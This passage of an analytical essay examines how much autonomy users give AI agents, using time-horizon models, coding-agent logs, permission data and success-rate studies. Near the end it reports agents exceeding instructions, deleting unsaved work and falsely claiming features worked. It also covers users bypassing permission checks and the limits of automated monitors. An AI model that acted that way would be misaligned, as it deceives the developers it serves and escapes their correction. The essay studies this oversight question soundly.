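The horizon drops out of cases 1 and 3 even if the failure rate isn't constant, as long as better agents stretch the success curve without changing its shape. Real progress may have looked like that, since Ord reports that Hamilton's estimates of the time scale changed as agents improved, while the estimates of the shape barely did. The success rate a user would choose does depend on the shape. With Hamilton's typical shape of 0.6, a user who loses nothing when the agent fails would choose 19% success, instead of the 37% she would choose with a constant failure rate. With METR's curve for Opus 4.5, the chance of success falls more slowly than the value of the task rises, so there would be no best length and she would take the longest task she could find.

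Other tests of the formula disagree with one another. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three types of curve over 10,664 runs, and a constant rate of decay fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. In the rest, success stayed high up to some task length and then collapsed. A user who knows that length can work just below it with few failures, but a small misjudgment would cause many. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that success falls faster than the formula implies. The success rate of Qwen3 30B, one of its ten AI models, fell from 75.8% on short tasks to 22.2% on tasks about four times as long, where the formula gives 33%. However, the average over all ten fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula gives 34% for an agent that starts at 76.3%.

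The model also assumes that a user who lengthens a task moves along the measured curve. Zhao points out that METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths, so the data can't confirm this assumption.

The assumption of one task at a time matters more. The programmer tries to get the most out of each task, which makes sense if she can start only a few a day. Suppose instead that she has a fixed backlog she can divide however she likes, that each piece is useful on its own, and that the effort of setting up a piece cancels out the value of 15 minutes' work. She then chooses the piece length t that maximizes e^(−rt) − 0.25/t, the net value per hour of backlog. With a 5-hour horizon she picks pieces of about 1.5 hours, which succeed 81% of the time. With a 10-hour horizon she picks 2-hour pieces, which succeed 87% of the time. Reliability now rises as the agent improves, even though failure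 still carries no penalty.

The agent works unsupervised in all four cases. Suppose that in case 3, with k = 9, the programmer gets a free reviewer who stops eight of every nine failures before they do harm. That leaves her with the same risk as at k = 1, so she moves from 45-minute tasks to 4.5-hour ones. The share of tasks that cause harm drops from 5% to 3%, but the harm is six times as large when it happens, so the expected harm per task more than triples. By choosing longer tasks, she loses the reviewer's protection, much as she would lose a better agent's.

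Real supervision also varies in how much it helps. *Cadence* (2026) added an automated monitor that periodically gave a coding agent advice. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed alone, it solved 23.9% with advice every 3 steps and 14.2% with advice every 15. On the 145 tasks it had solved alone, frequent advice made the results worse. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) looks for where to place checks so that a multi-step task stays correct with the fewest interruptions.

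### When users misjudge the horizon

So far the programmer has known h exactly. If she believes it is H, and sizes a task for a success rate p, the rate she actually gets is

p^(H/h)

Overestimating the horizon loses her more than underestimating it. When k = 9, she aims for 95% success. If she believes the horizon is half its true length, she delegates tasks that are too short and loses about a quarter of the possible gain. If she believes it is twice its true length, she gets 90% success, which is almost exactly the break-even point, and loses about 95% of the gain. A user who is unsure of h therefore has a self-interested reason to leave some margin.

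Estimates of a system's limit are very uncertain. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A case 1 user who relied on that estimate would expect 37% success, but would get 7% if the true horizon were at the bottom of the range and 79% if it were at the top. A correction that METR made in early 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, enough to reduce her 37% to 29%. The kind of work can matter far more. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, so a job sized for 95% success on software would succeed about 12% of the time at best on those tasks.

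Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed may not help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate their chances before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. In the model, a user who believed them would overestimate the horizon nearly sixfold. Telling the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates.

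People also tend to be too optimistic. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants judged how likely a language model's answers were to be right, and they generally overestimated this likelihood on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right than the explanations people read. Explanations that convey uncertainty can narrow the gap, according to the study's lead author, Mark Steyvers, quoted by UC Irvine (2025).

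A more capable system can make this worse. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of two systems that both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else, and the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees the second system do multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from it than from the first.

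Researchers showed survey participants how an unnamed system had answered one question and asked whether it would get another right. They used 18,972 of these judgments to predict which questions people would give to real systems. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models did worse on those questions than smaller ones, because people drew overconfident conclusions from a few good answers. The study used question-answering models from 2024 or earlier, so its findings may not apply to today's agents, but users still have to guess from an agent's work on easier tasks whether it can do harder ones.

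Users are slow to correct these beliefs with experience. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports 7,200 trials with 240 people. Participants carried over impressions of the AI from unrelated tasks and adjusted too little when they saw new results. Those who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more to it. Slow learning can keep an overconfident user on tasks that are too long for the system. After an upgrade, it may also keep a cautious user on her old tasks, which would preserve a margin below the system's limit for a while.

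### What each case predicts for real data

| Case | Task length when the horizon doubles | Failure rate per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Failure costs nothing | Doubles | High and unchanged |
| 2. Fixed cost per failure | More than doubles | Rises |
| 3. Cost grows with the task | Doubles | Unchanged, and lower where users pay more for mistakes |
| 4. No longer tasks available | Unchanged | Falls, eventually by about half |

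An increase in task length would fit cases 1, 2 and 3, so researchers also need to know how often the tasks fail. If failure rates stay flat, researchers can distinguish case 1 from case 3 by comparing kinds of work. In case 3, users would give an agent shorter tasks, or check it more, when they bear the consequences of its mistakes, but not when someone else does. In case 2, people for whom failures are expensive would start using agents only after the horizon passes some threshold, so new users would appear in the data along with new tasks.

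Flat task lengths would fit case 4 only if supervision and access also haven't changed. Averages can also mislead, because if half of a company's work has a natural limit and the other half doesn't, its overall failure rate could fall while the failures in the open-ended half grow larger with every new release.

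## How much freedom do users give coding agents?

Coding agents offer some of the best evidence on whether users keep AI systems well within their reliable limits, because the software logs every action and every human reply. Researchers can use these logs to measure how long an agent works alone and how often someone stops it. The logs provide much less evidence about whether the finished work was good.

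### How a coding agent works

When a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing login test, the agent's software sends the request to a language model. The model replies with a tool call, which is an instruction to do something outside the model, such as opening a file. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then issues the next call. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Everything from the user's message to that answer is a turn, and a session is a series of turns in one conversation.

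*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured this loop in the logs of 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The average turn contained 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes, but half of all turns had two calls or fewer. Only 4% of calls ran for more than a minute, but they took up 85% of the time spent on tools. An agent that works through a 40-minute turn may therefore have made a hundred decisions alone or just waited for one slow test run.

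When Anthropic studied Claude Code in early 2026, the default settings required users to approve each action, meaning a single tool call, before the agent took it. Users who approve an action can still read, test or throw away the finished code. They can also choose auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, and then supervise by watching and interrupting or by checking the result at the end. Requiring approval limits the agent's access as well as providing supervision, since the agent can't delete a file until someone agrees.

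### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) combines records of whole Claude Code sessions with a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The researchers couldn't link the API calls into sessions, so they analyzed each one separately. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude judge how complex each task was and whether a person was involved. They checked these labels against internal data where they could.

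The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns got much longer. Anthropic reports that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. It peaked in early January 2026 and fell somewhat after the middle of that month. Anthropic offers two possible reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

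People with more experience approved fewer actions by hand. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic explains that newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they vet each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when something goes wrong.

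The API records show a similar pattern. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Approving every step also becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of steps. The stakes were usually low, and only 0.8% of all sampled actions appeared irreversible.

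Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

These stops could preserve some of the margin, because they don't depend on the user noticing the problem. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Some of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested overrated their chances of success, and an agent that does this may also fail to ask when it should.

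### Deployment overhang or weaker supervision?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls the "deployment overhang". It bases this on how turn lengths grew, METR's measurements and its own employees' results.

Anthropic reasons that if turns grew longer only because the models improved, their length would have jumped at each release. It rose smoothly instead, which suggests that users were making more use of abilities the models already had. This also supports the less comfortable interpretation that users were shrinking the margin between what they asked of the models and what the models could reliably do. However, a gradual switch to newer models could also produce a smooth rise.

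Anthropic also contrasts Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because the horizon is based on how long tasks take people. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of continuous work covers three and a half hours of human work.

That is within the model's 50% horizon but far beyond its 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so a user who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time may have no margin on the longest turns. The median turn would cover less than four minutes of human work, for a safety factor of about 7 at that success rate. The conversion is rough, since an agent may spend much of a turn waiting and a user may spread one task over many turns. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's conclusion is much better supported for ordinary turns than for the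 longest ones.

The employee data are the best evidence that agents can work with less supervision without doing worse work. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and people who work for the developer may be unusually good at noticing when the agent goes wrong. Anthropic doesn't report a comparable success rate for its customers.

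A rival interpretation is that users are gradually supervising agents less. They stop approving actions one by one because the requests are tedious and nothing has gone badly wrong yet, much as Rasmussen's crews might drop a check that rarely caught anything. Anthropic counters that the extra interruptions indicate active monitoring.

Anthropic's own breakdown of why people interrupt makes that answer less convincing. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had enough help. If the same mix holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3 turns out of 100. That figure doesn't show how closely they watched the other 97. Anthropic also notes that experienced users might interrupt more because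 they attempt harder tasks.

Both readings can be true, because a margin can be wide and still be shrinking. They conflict over whether monitoring catches the mistakes that step-by-step approval would have caught. Turn lengths and interruption rates don't measure that. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many harmful actions get through under each kind of supervision on similar tasks.

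### Who the users are

The people who trust agents from the start may also use them most, which could explain why auto-approval rises with experience even if nobody became more trusting. Anthropic's comparison covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Someone who quit after 30 sessions appears only among the new users.

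Changes in the user base can also hide a change in habits. Suppose new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%, and each group accounts for half the sessions. The overall rate is 30%. If the number of sessions doubles because of new users, the rate drops to 25%, although nobody has become more careful. Similarly, the stable median turn length could hide longer turns among people who had used the product for months.

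The default settings complicate the comparison further. Everyone started with manual approval, so some users who switched away from it were only setting up the tool as they had always wanted it. Turn length also reflects several changes, and Anthropic could measure only their net effect. Harder tasks make turns longer, while faster models and splitting the work among several agents at once make them shorter.

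### Permission settings in June 2026

Anthropic published newer figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). As of June, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or chosen not to be asked again about a type of command. Of command-line users, 49.5% had written a standing permission that let commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of those permissions were broad enough to allow almost any command, and the share of users with one was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

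The 62% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes users who waived a check once along with those who never see a prompt, and for any fixed group of people it can only go up. The 25% figure doesn't show that users had become more cautious since February, because a session can begin with checks on and still run without any manual approval.

The spread of standing permissions is better evidence that people are giving up some of their safety margin, because it is a trend and because a permission stays in force after the user has forgotten about it. These users are giving the agent more access, so it can immediately make mistakes that would once have needed someone's consent.

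Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. Users who read every prompt might also approve 97% if nearly all the requests were harmless, but paid testers in an experiment for Anthropic let most of the dangerous commands through. The rejected plans suggest that people do pay attention when asked about the direction of the work.

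Anthropic had a reason to present manual approval as weak, because it was announcing an automated replacement. On August 14, that automated check became the default for new sessions on several plans, so a session that runs without manual approval after that date may reflect Anthropic's default instead of the user's decision to supervise less.

### Independent records of real sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had opted into logging. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, which is broadly in line with Anthropic's findings. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns.

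Baumann and colleagues found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, much less often than in Anthropic's study. Part of the gap may come from different counting methods, since Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted uses of a dedicated question tool, while Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping.

They also counted the complaints users made after a turn ended, which Anthropic's interruption rate leaves out. In about 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. When users did interrupt, they often did so just as the agent had finished planning and was about to start. The tool call that marks this moment made up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Together with the rejected plans, this suggests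 that many people check the plan and the result but leave the steps in between to the agent.

Baumann and colleagues nonetheless conclude that autonomy is "outpacing oversight". The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, while interruption rates stayed stable. Commits from these sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. If users were checking agents more closely to match the extra work they hand over, they would probably have interrupted more often.

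The security comparison can't show that weaker supervision caused the flaws. An automatic scanner counted them, and people may use agents most on the kinds of software where such flaws are common. Newly added projects could account for some of the growth in agent-written code, since the number of sessions more than tripled between April and September. The sample consists of early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The data excludes sessions whose output the user abandoned completely, so the agents probably failed more often than the records show.

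A much larger study, *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that includes an agent. The sessions came from 3.2 million users in the United States during one week of June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, and one in ten ran longer than about 6.5 minutes. The median session lasted 4.2 minutes, but one in ten lasted about three hours or more.

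Agents initiated 87% of the calls to a language model because they work in steps. Each turn starts with exactly one call that the user initiates and contains 6.6 calls on average, so the high percentage isn't evidence that agents work without supervision. In a typical session with more than one turn, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for the user, so the three-hour sessions probably involved much less than three hours of agent work. The data don't appear to include approvals, so they can't show how closely people watched.

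Some long turns were long because the agent was failing. About 9% of turns contained a run of failures and retries, with a median of 36 model calls. Half an hour spent trying to repair a mistake counts the same as a successful half-hour job, so a rise in the 99.9th percentile of turn length could partly mean that users let struggling agents run longer before stopping them.

| Source | Product and period | Median turn | Long turns | Turns that users interrupt |
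|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, late 2025 to early 2026 | 45 seconds | 1 in 1,000 over 45 minutes at the peak | 5% to 9% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code, February to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 1 in 1,000 over 55 minutes | 4.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, June 2026 | 63 seconds | 1 in 10 over 6.5 minutes | Not reported |

Copilot also has a cloud version, which takes an assigned task and returns a pull request, a proposed change that a project can merge or close. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) examined 7,581 of these pull requests from August to November 2025. In 58% of them, nobody gave the agent further instructions after assigning the task. When people did step in, they typically did so twice.

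A lack of further instructions doesn't mean that people accepted the work unchecked. Projects merged 62% of the requests that received none, and developers had added their own changes to 38% of those merged requests. Projects merged about 22% of all requests without further instructions or human edits, and somebody may still have read those first. The merge rate was higher, at 78%, for requests with human feedback. The feedback may have improved the work, or people may have spent their effort on the most promising requests.

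People also decide when most of these agents start. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), failed automated checks and software alerts triggered only about 2% of recorded Copilot cloud sessions. Another 11% began through routes that either a person or a program could have used, such as GitHub's API, Copilot chat or connected services.

### What developers report

Users appear more cautious in surveys than in the settings data. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 63% of the 1,100 developers and other professionals surveyed in late April rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. About 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. These answers are compatible with Anthropic's finding that 62% of its users had waived a check at least once, because someone who has done so once may still do it rarely.

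The research firm SlashData surveyed 2,063 developers for the third quarter of 2026. ITmedia reported in October that only 7% said nothing limited the autonomy they gave agents, while 34% said they held back because it was hard to estimate a task's cost before running it. SlashData concluded that the three leading obstacles concerned control rather than ability: what an agent could access, how much code it would change and what it would cost.

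This supports the idea of a deployment overhang, since many developers limit what they delegate for reasons other than doubt that the agent can do the task. But it also suggests that part of the overhang comes from how vendors price agents. A developer who keeps tasks short to avoid an unpredictable bill could start assigning longer ones as soon as the vendor quotes a price in advance. SlashData expects developers to delegate more if costs become predictable.

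### Typical users and the heaviest users

The typical user seems to give coding agents tasks well short of the longest they can reliably handle. In three separate sets of records, the median turn lasted about a minute or less, and in one of them users pushed back or interrupted on half of their prompts. Users leave less margin in the access they grant. Short turns offer little protection against that risk, because an agent with broad permissions can delete the wrong folder in a few seconds.

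The heaviest users are harder to judge because the published figures mostly count turns and sessions, not people. Someone who runs five sessions a day, each with about six turns (the Copilot average), would have a one-in-a-thousand turn about once a month, so the 45-minute turns don't have to come from a small group of reckless users. Heavy use may have become ordinary. In a later study of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

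Even so, experienced users have probably used up part of their margin. They auto-approve at about twice the rate of newcomers, and on their longest jobs they may be relying on the agent well beyond its 80% horizon. In that case, their main protection is catching mistakes as they watch the agent or review the result.

Users don't seem to have used all of the agents' added capability. If the two Claude Code samples were comparable, the 99.9th percentile turn would have grown by about a fifth, from 45 minutes to 55, while METR's 50% time horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 alone. However, faster agents can fit more work into the same 55 minutes, so the demands on them may have grown more than turn length has.

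## How hard are the tasks people hand over?

When an AI system improves, people can keep giving it the same tasks and have it succeed more often, or give it harder tasks and have it succeed about as often as before. Records of real use can show which they did.

Evans's fraction f, which he devised for road safety, can express anything in between. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of the tasks people give it, and a new version would succeed on 80% of the same tasks. If the success rate in real use rises to 80%, f is 0. If it rises only to 70% because people have moved to harder tasks, f is −0.5, and if it stays at 60%, f is −1. Calculating f requires the success rate before the upgrade, the rate after it, and the rate the new version would have reached on the old tasks.

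### Success rates in everyday use of Claude

Anthropic first measured Claude's success rates systematically in January 2026, according to The Decoder. For that month's report in its Economic Index series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat product, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, all from November 13 to 20, 2025. Most used Claude Sonnet 4.5. An API record is a single prompt with Claude's response, and it may come from the middle of a longer job.

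As in its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude read the transcripts. Claude matched each one to a task in O*NET, a US database of what workers in each occupation do, estimated how long a competent professional would need without AI, and judged whether the task had succeeded. Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and used internal and synthetic data to check the API measures. Anthropic claims only that the measures are "directionally accurate", so they are more reliable for comparing success rates between kinds of task than for establishing the rates themselves. Claude also can't see what happens after a conversation ends, so it may count a script that breaks a week later as a success.

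| | Claude.ai | API | METR's test of Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | Users | Developers and businesses | METR |
| Average time a person would need | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours | – |
| Overall success rate | 67% | 49% | – |
| Task length at 50% success | about 19 hours | 3.5 hours | about 2 hours |

On the API, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The decline would be much steeper under Ord's constant-failure-rate formula, by which a system with a 3.5-hour horizon should complete about 91% of half-hour tasks. API customers saw about 60%. Errors in Claude's time estimates could explain part of the difference, because they mix long tasks in with short ones. Still, operators can't assume that a short task is well within what the system can do reliably.

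### Why the horizons differ

Claude.ai users can split a job into steps and correct mistakes along the way. If Claude has a two-hour horizon and its success follows Ord's formula, it would complete a four-hour job in one go 25% of the time. Suppose a user instead splits the job into four one-hour pieces, checks each piece, and asks for one more attempt if it is wrong. Each piece succeeds 71% of the time on the first attempt and 91% of the time with the extra one, so the whole job succeeds about 70% of the time. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is often untrue if the agent simply tries again, but a user who explains the mistake gives Claude new information.

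The 19-hour figure therefore applies to Claude working with an attentive person. A company that relied on this figure when letting Claude work alone would probably give it tasks beyond what it can reliably do.

Users also choose which tasks to bring. Suppose Claude always completes half of all four-hour tasks and never completes the rest. METR, which gives every agent the same collection of tasks, would measure 50% success. Users who have learned to recognize the tasks Claude can't do might bring only one of them for every four it can do, and they would see 80% success. Anthropic adds that users weigh the work of setting up a task against the time they would save if Claude succeeded.

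Small errors in Claude's judgments also have a large effect on these horizons, because the lines are nearly flat. The API line falls by roughly 3 percentage points for each extra hour of task length. If Claude's judgments were 5 points too generous at every task length, the true crossing point would be about 2 hours instead of 3.5, the same as METR's. The Claude.ai line falls by only about 1 point an hour, so the same error would reduce 19 hours to about 14. Anthropic had to extrapolate to get the 19-hour figure.

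The same choices by users make it hard to see the effect of a better model. Anthropic warns that a stronger model might not improve these success rates, because people may bring harder versions of the same O*NET task. For example, the most common task in both samples, modifying software to correct errors, could mean changing one line or reorganizing a whole program. In a shorter summary, Anthropic (2026) predicts that people will give Claude harder tasks as it improves and that Claude will probably also succeed more often. In Evans's terms, that prediction puts f between −1 and 0.

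### What changed after Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 shortly after it took the November sample. METR put that model's 50% horizon at nearly five hours, more than twice the figure for Sonnet 4.5. The March edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) uses a new sample from February 5 to 12, 2026, which allows a comparison from before and after the release.

The average time a person would need to do a task handed to Claude.ai fell by about 2 minutes, and the schooling needed to understand people's prompts fell from 12.2 years to 11.9. If the same people had been using Claude in both months, this would suggest that they hadn't used the improvement for longer tasks.

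But the users and the products had changed. New sign-ups brought in more casual users, and personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to the API, partly through Claude Code. A programmer who moved her hardest jobs to Claude Code would have made the average Claude.ai task easier, even if she was asking more of Claude overall. Many people also hadn't switched to the stronger models. Among paying Claude.ai users, Opus models handled only 51% of usage.

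Supervision also fluctuated. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which users gave Claude a task and let it finish with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Collaborative use increased slightly more by February, although Claude rated users as giving it more autonomy over decisions.

Anthropic discusses the February changes in terms of task difficulty but doesn't say whether overall success rose. For the June edition, Shinde reports in *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year* that almost 93% of conversations produced a tangible output, such as an explanation, a document or a script. That figure can't be compared with the 67% success rate from November, because it includes outputs that are faulty.

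### Experienced users and harder tasks

The March edition also compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced users brought more work tasks and fewer personal ones, and their prompts took more education to understand. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation.

When Anthropic compared experienced and newer users on the same narrowly defined tasks, the gap in success rates shrank to about 3 points. This suggests that experienced users did better partly because they chose tasks at which Claude succeeds more often. They seemed to take on harder work, but it may have been harder for a person without being harder for Claude.

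After Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country, the difference was about 4 points. Practice could explain it, since experienced users were more likely to work through a task with Claude step by step than to hand it over whole. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical, and that people who got poor results may have quit before six months.

Users also match the model to the task. On Claude.ai, they chose an Opus model for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. The share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 on the API for every additional $10 in the hourly wage of people who normally do the work. Using stronger models for harder tasks can preserve a margin of capability, but it also means that the strongest model may not have the highest success rate.

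### Seven months of coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to testing whether tasks have become harder over time. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimates what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate rose by 27%. It rose by about 43% for building software and 32% for fixing it, so a shift between kinds of work can't explain the whole increase.

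Success rates rose over the same period in sessions that produced code. Under Anthropic's strictest measure, a session counts as a success only if Claude judges it one and the transcript contains at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a passing test, a matching code commit or the user's confirmation. By that measure, 34% of code-producing sessions by people in software jobs succeeded, compared with 29% of those by people in other jobs. These rates are low partly because a session can go well without leaving such evidence.

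If more valuable tasks are also harder for Claude, then users gave it harder work and it still succeeded more often. That would count against the claim that people use up the whole improvement by handing over harder tasks. But price is a rough guide to difficulty. Writing a long, routine report may cost more than fixing a small bug that Claude can't find. Measured success could also rise only because users ask Claude to run tests more often, which leaves more evidence in the transcript.

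The user's knowledge of the task seems to affect the margin too. Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user understood the task, then compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work and similar estimated value. Novices met the strictest measure of success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, experts met it 15% of the time and novices 4%.

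Experts also handed over more work at a time, with a typical prompt leading to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with 5 for a novice's prompt. A longer run of unsupervised actions doesn't necessarily bring Claude closer to the limit of what it can reliably do if the person has given precise instructions and can recognize a bad result. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it judged expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well may therefore have made the user look more expert.

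### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published similar data on its own staff. In September 2026, it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's researchers gave coding agents longer and more complex tasks as the year went on. Success rates generally rose in several categories of difficulty.

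These results look like a partial use of the margin, but the overall success rate can fall even when success rises in every category. Suppose agents' success rises from 80% to 85% on easy tasks and from 40% to 50% on hard ones. If hard tasks grow from a fifth of the work to half of it, the overall success rate falls from 72% to 67.5%. The researchers see more failures from better agents because they hand over a larger share of hard tasks.

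The higher success rates reported in some categories also don't guarantee a longer horizon at high reliability. For example, agents' success on four-hour research tasks could double from 30% to 60% between January and July while their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, stayed at 15 minutes.

A horizon that stayed at 15 minutes, like this one, would have at least two possible explanations. Researchers might have given the agents messier 15-minute tasks as the agents improved. If the July agents completed 80% of July's 15-minute tasks but could have completed 90% of January's, the researchers would have used up the whole improvement at that length. Or the agents might have become no better at short research tasks, whatever their progress on benchmarks. They would then have completed 80% of January's tasks too, and there would have been no new margin to use up.

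The way OpenAI counts success adds to the uncertainty. The Rundown AI points out that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and that the success charts leave out uncertain outcomes. If every task that needed intervention would have failed without it, and the reported success rate for tasks of that length were 70%, the agents alone would succeed less than 35% of the time. If 60 tasks in 100 succeeded, 20 failed and 20 were uncertain, the chart would show 75%, although the true rate could be from 60% to 80%. Harder tasks may well have more uncertain outcomes, so the charted rate could hold steady even as the true rate falls.

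### How failures look to users

Success rates also don't measure how much trouble a failure causes the user. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied this in 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 public software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, then ran another automated check to discard any that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a random sample to be genuine.

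The most common problem was breaking an explicit instruction, which agents did in 38% of episodes. In one, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Agents misread what the developer wanted in 27% of episodes and misreported their own work in 23%, for instance by claiming that a feature worked when it didn't. Faulty code appeared in only 18%. An episode could have more than one of these problems.

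In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history. But this record depends heavily on supervision, and some of the minor failures could have become serious if nobody had been watching. Only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in only 3% did the agent correct itself.

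The rate of visible failures per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the fall could come from a change in the tools people used, rather than from users staying further within the systems' limits. Command-line agents had 0.051 visible failures per message, compared with 0.132 for agents inside a code editor, and command-line sessions made up more of the later data. If the command-line share of messages grew from 10% to 50%, the overall rate would fall by about a quarter even if neither kind of agent improved.

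Damage by command-line agents was also more likely to affect something outside the project, such as an online service. This happened in 8% of their episodes with system damage, compared with under 2% for agents in code editors. Fewer complaints may therefore go together with more serious failures.

Developers may also complain less because they check the work less. The study can't detect mistakes that nobody noticed or that developers fixed without complaining. Failures to follow instructions and false reports of success made up a growing share of the visible failures. False reports are especially likely to hide that tasks are getting closer to the limits of what a system can reliably do, because a user who believes the reports has less reason to check the work.

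### The missing measurement

The Claude Code data come closest to satisfying the test because they show both task value and success rising. They suggest that people didn't use the whole margin, but they can't show how much people did use, because Anthropic hasn't reported how well the newer models would have done on the October tasks. Suppose the strict success rate rose from 28% to 34%. If the newer models would also have reached 34% on the October tasks, users kept the whole improvement. If they would have reached 40%, users gave up half of it, and if 50%, almost three quarters.

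To measure this, a company could save a sample of real tasks, with the users' consent and all the files involved, and run each new model on them. People who don't know which model did the work could check the results. The company would also have to record how much help users gave, since more supervision could also raise the success rate. Chat conversations would be hard to reuse, because a user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote. Coding and research tasks would be easier, since the company can restore the original files and rerun the task.

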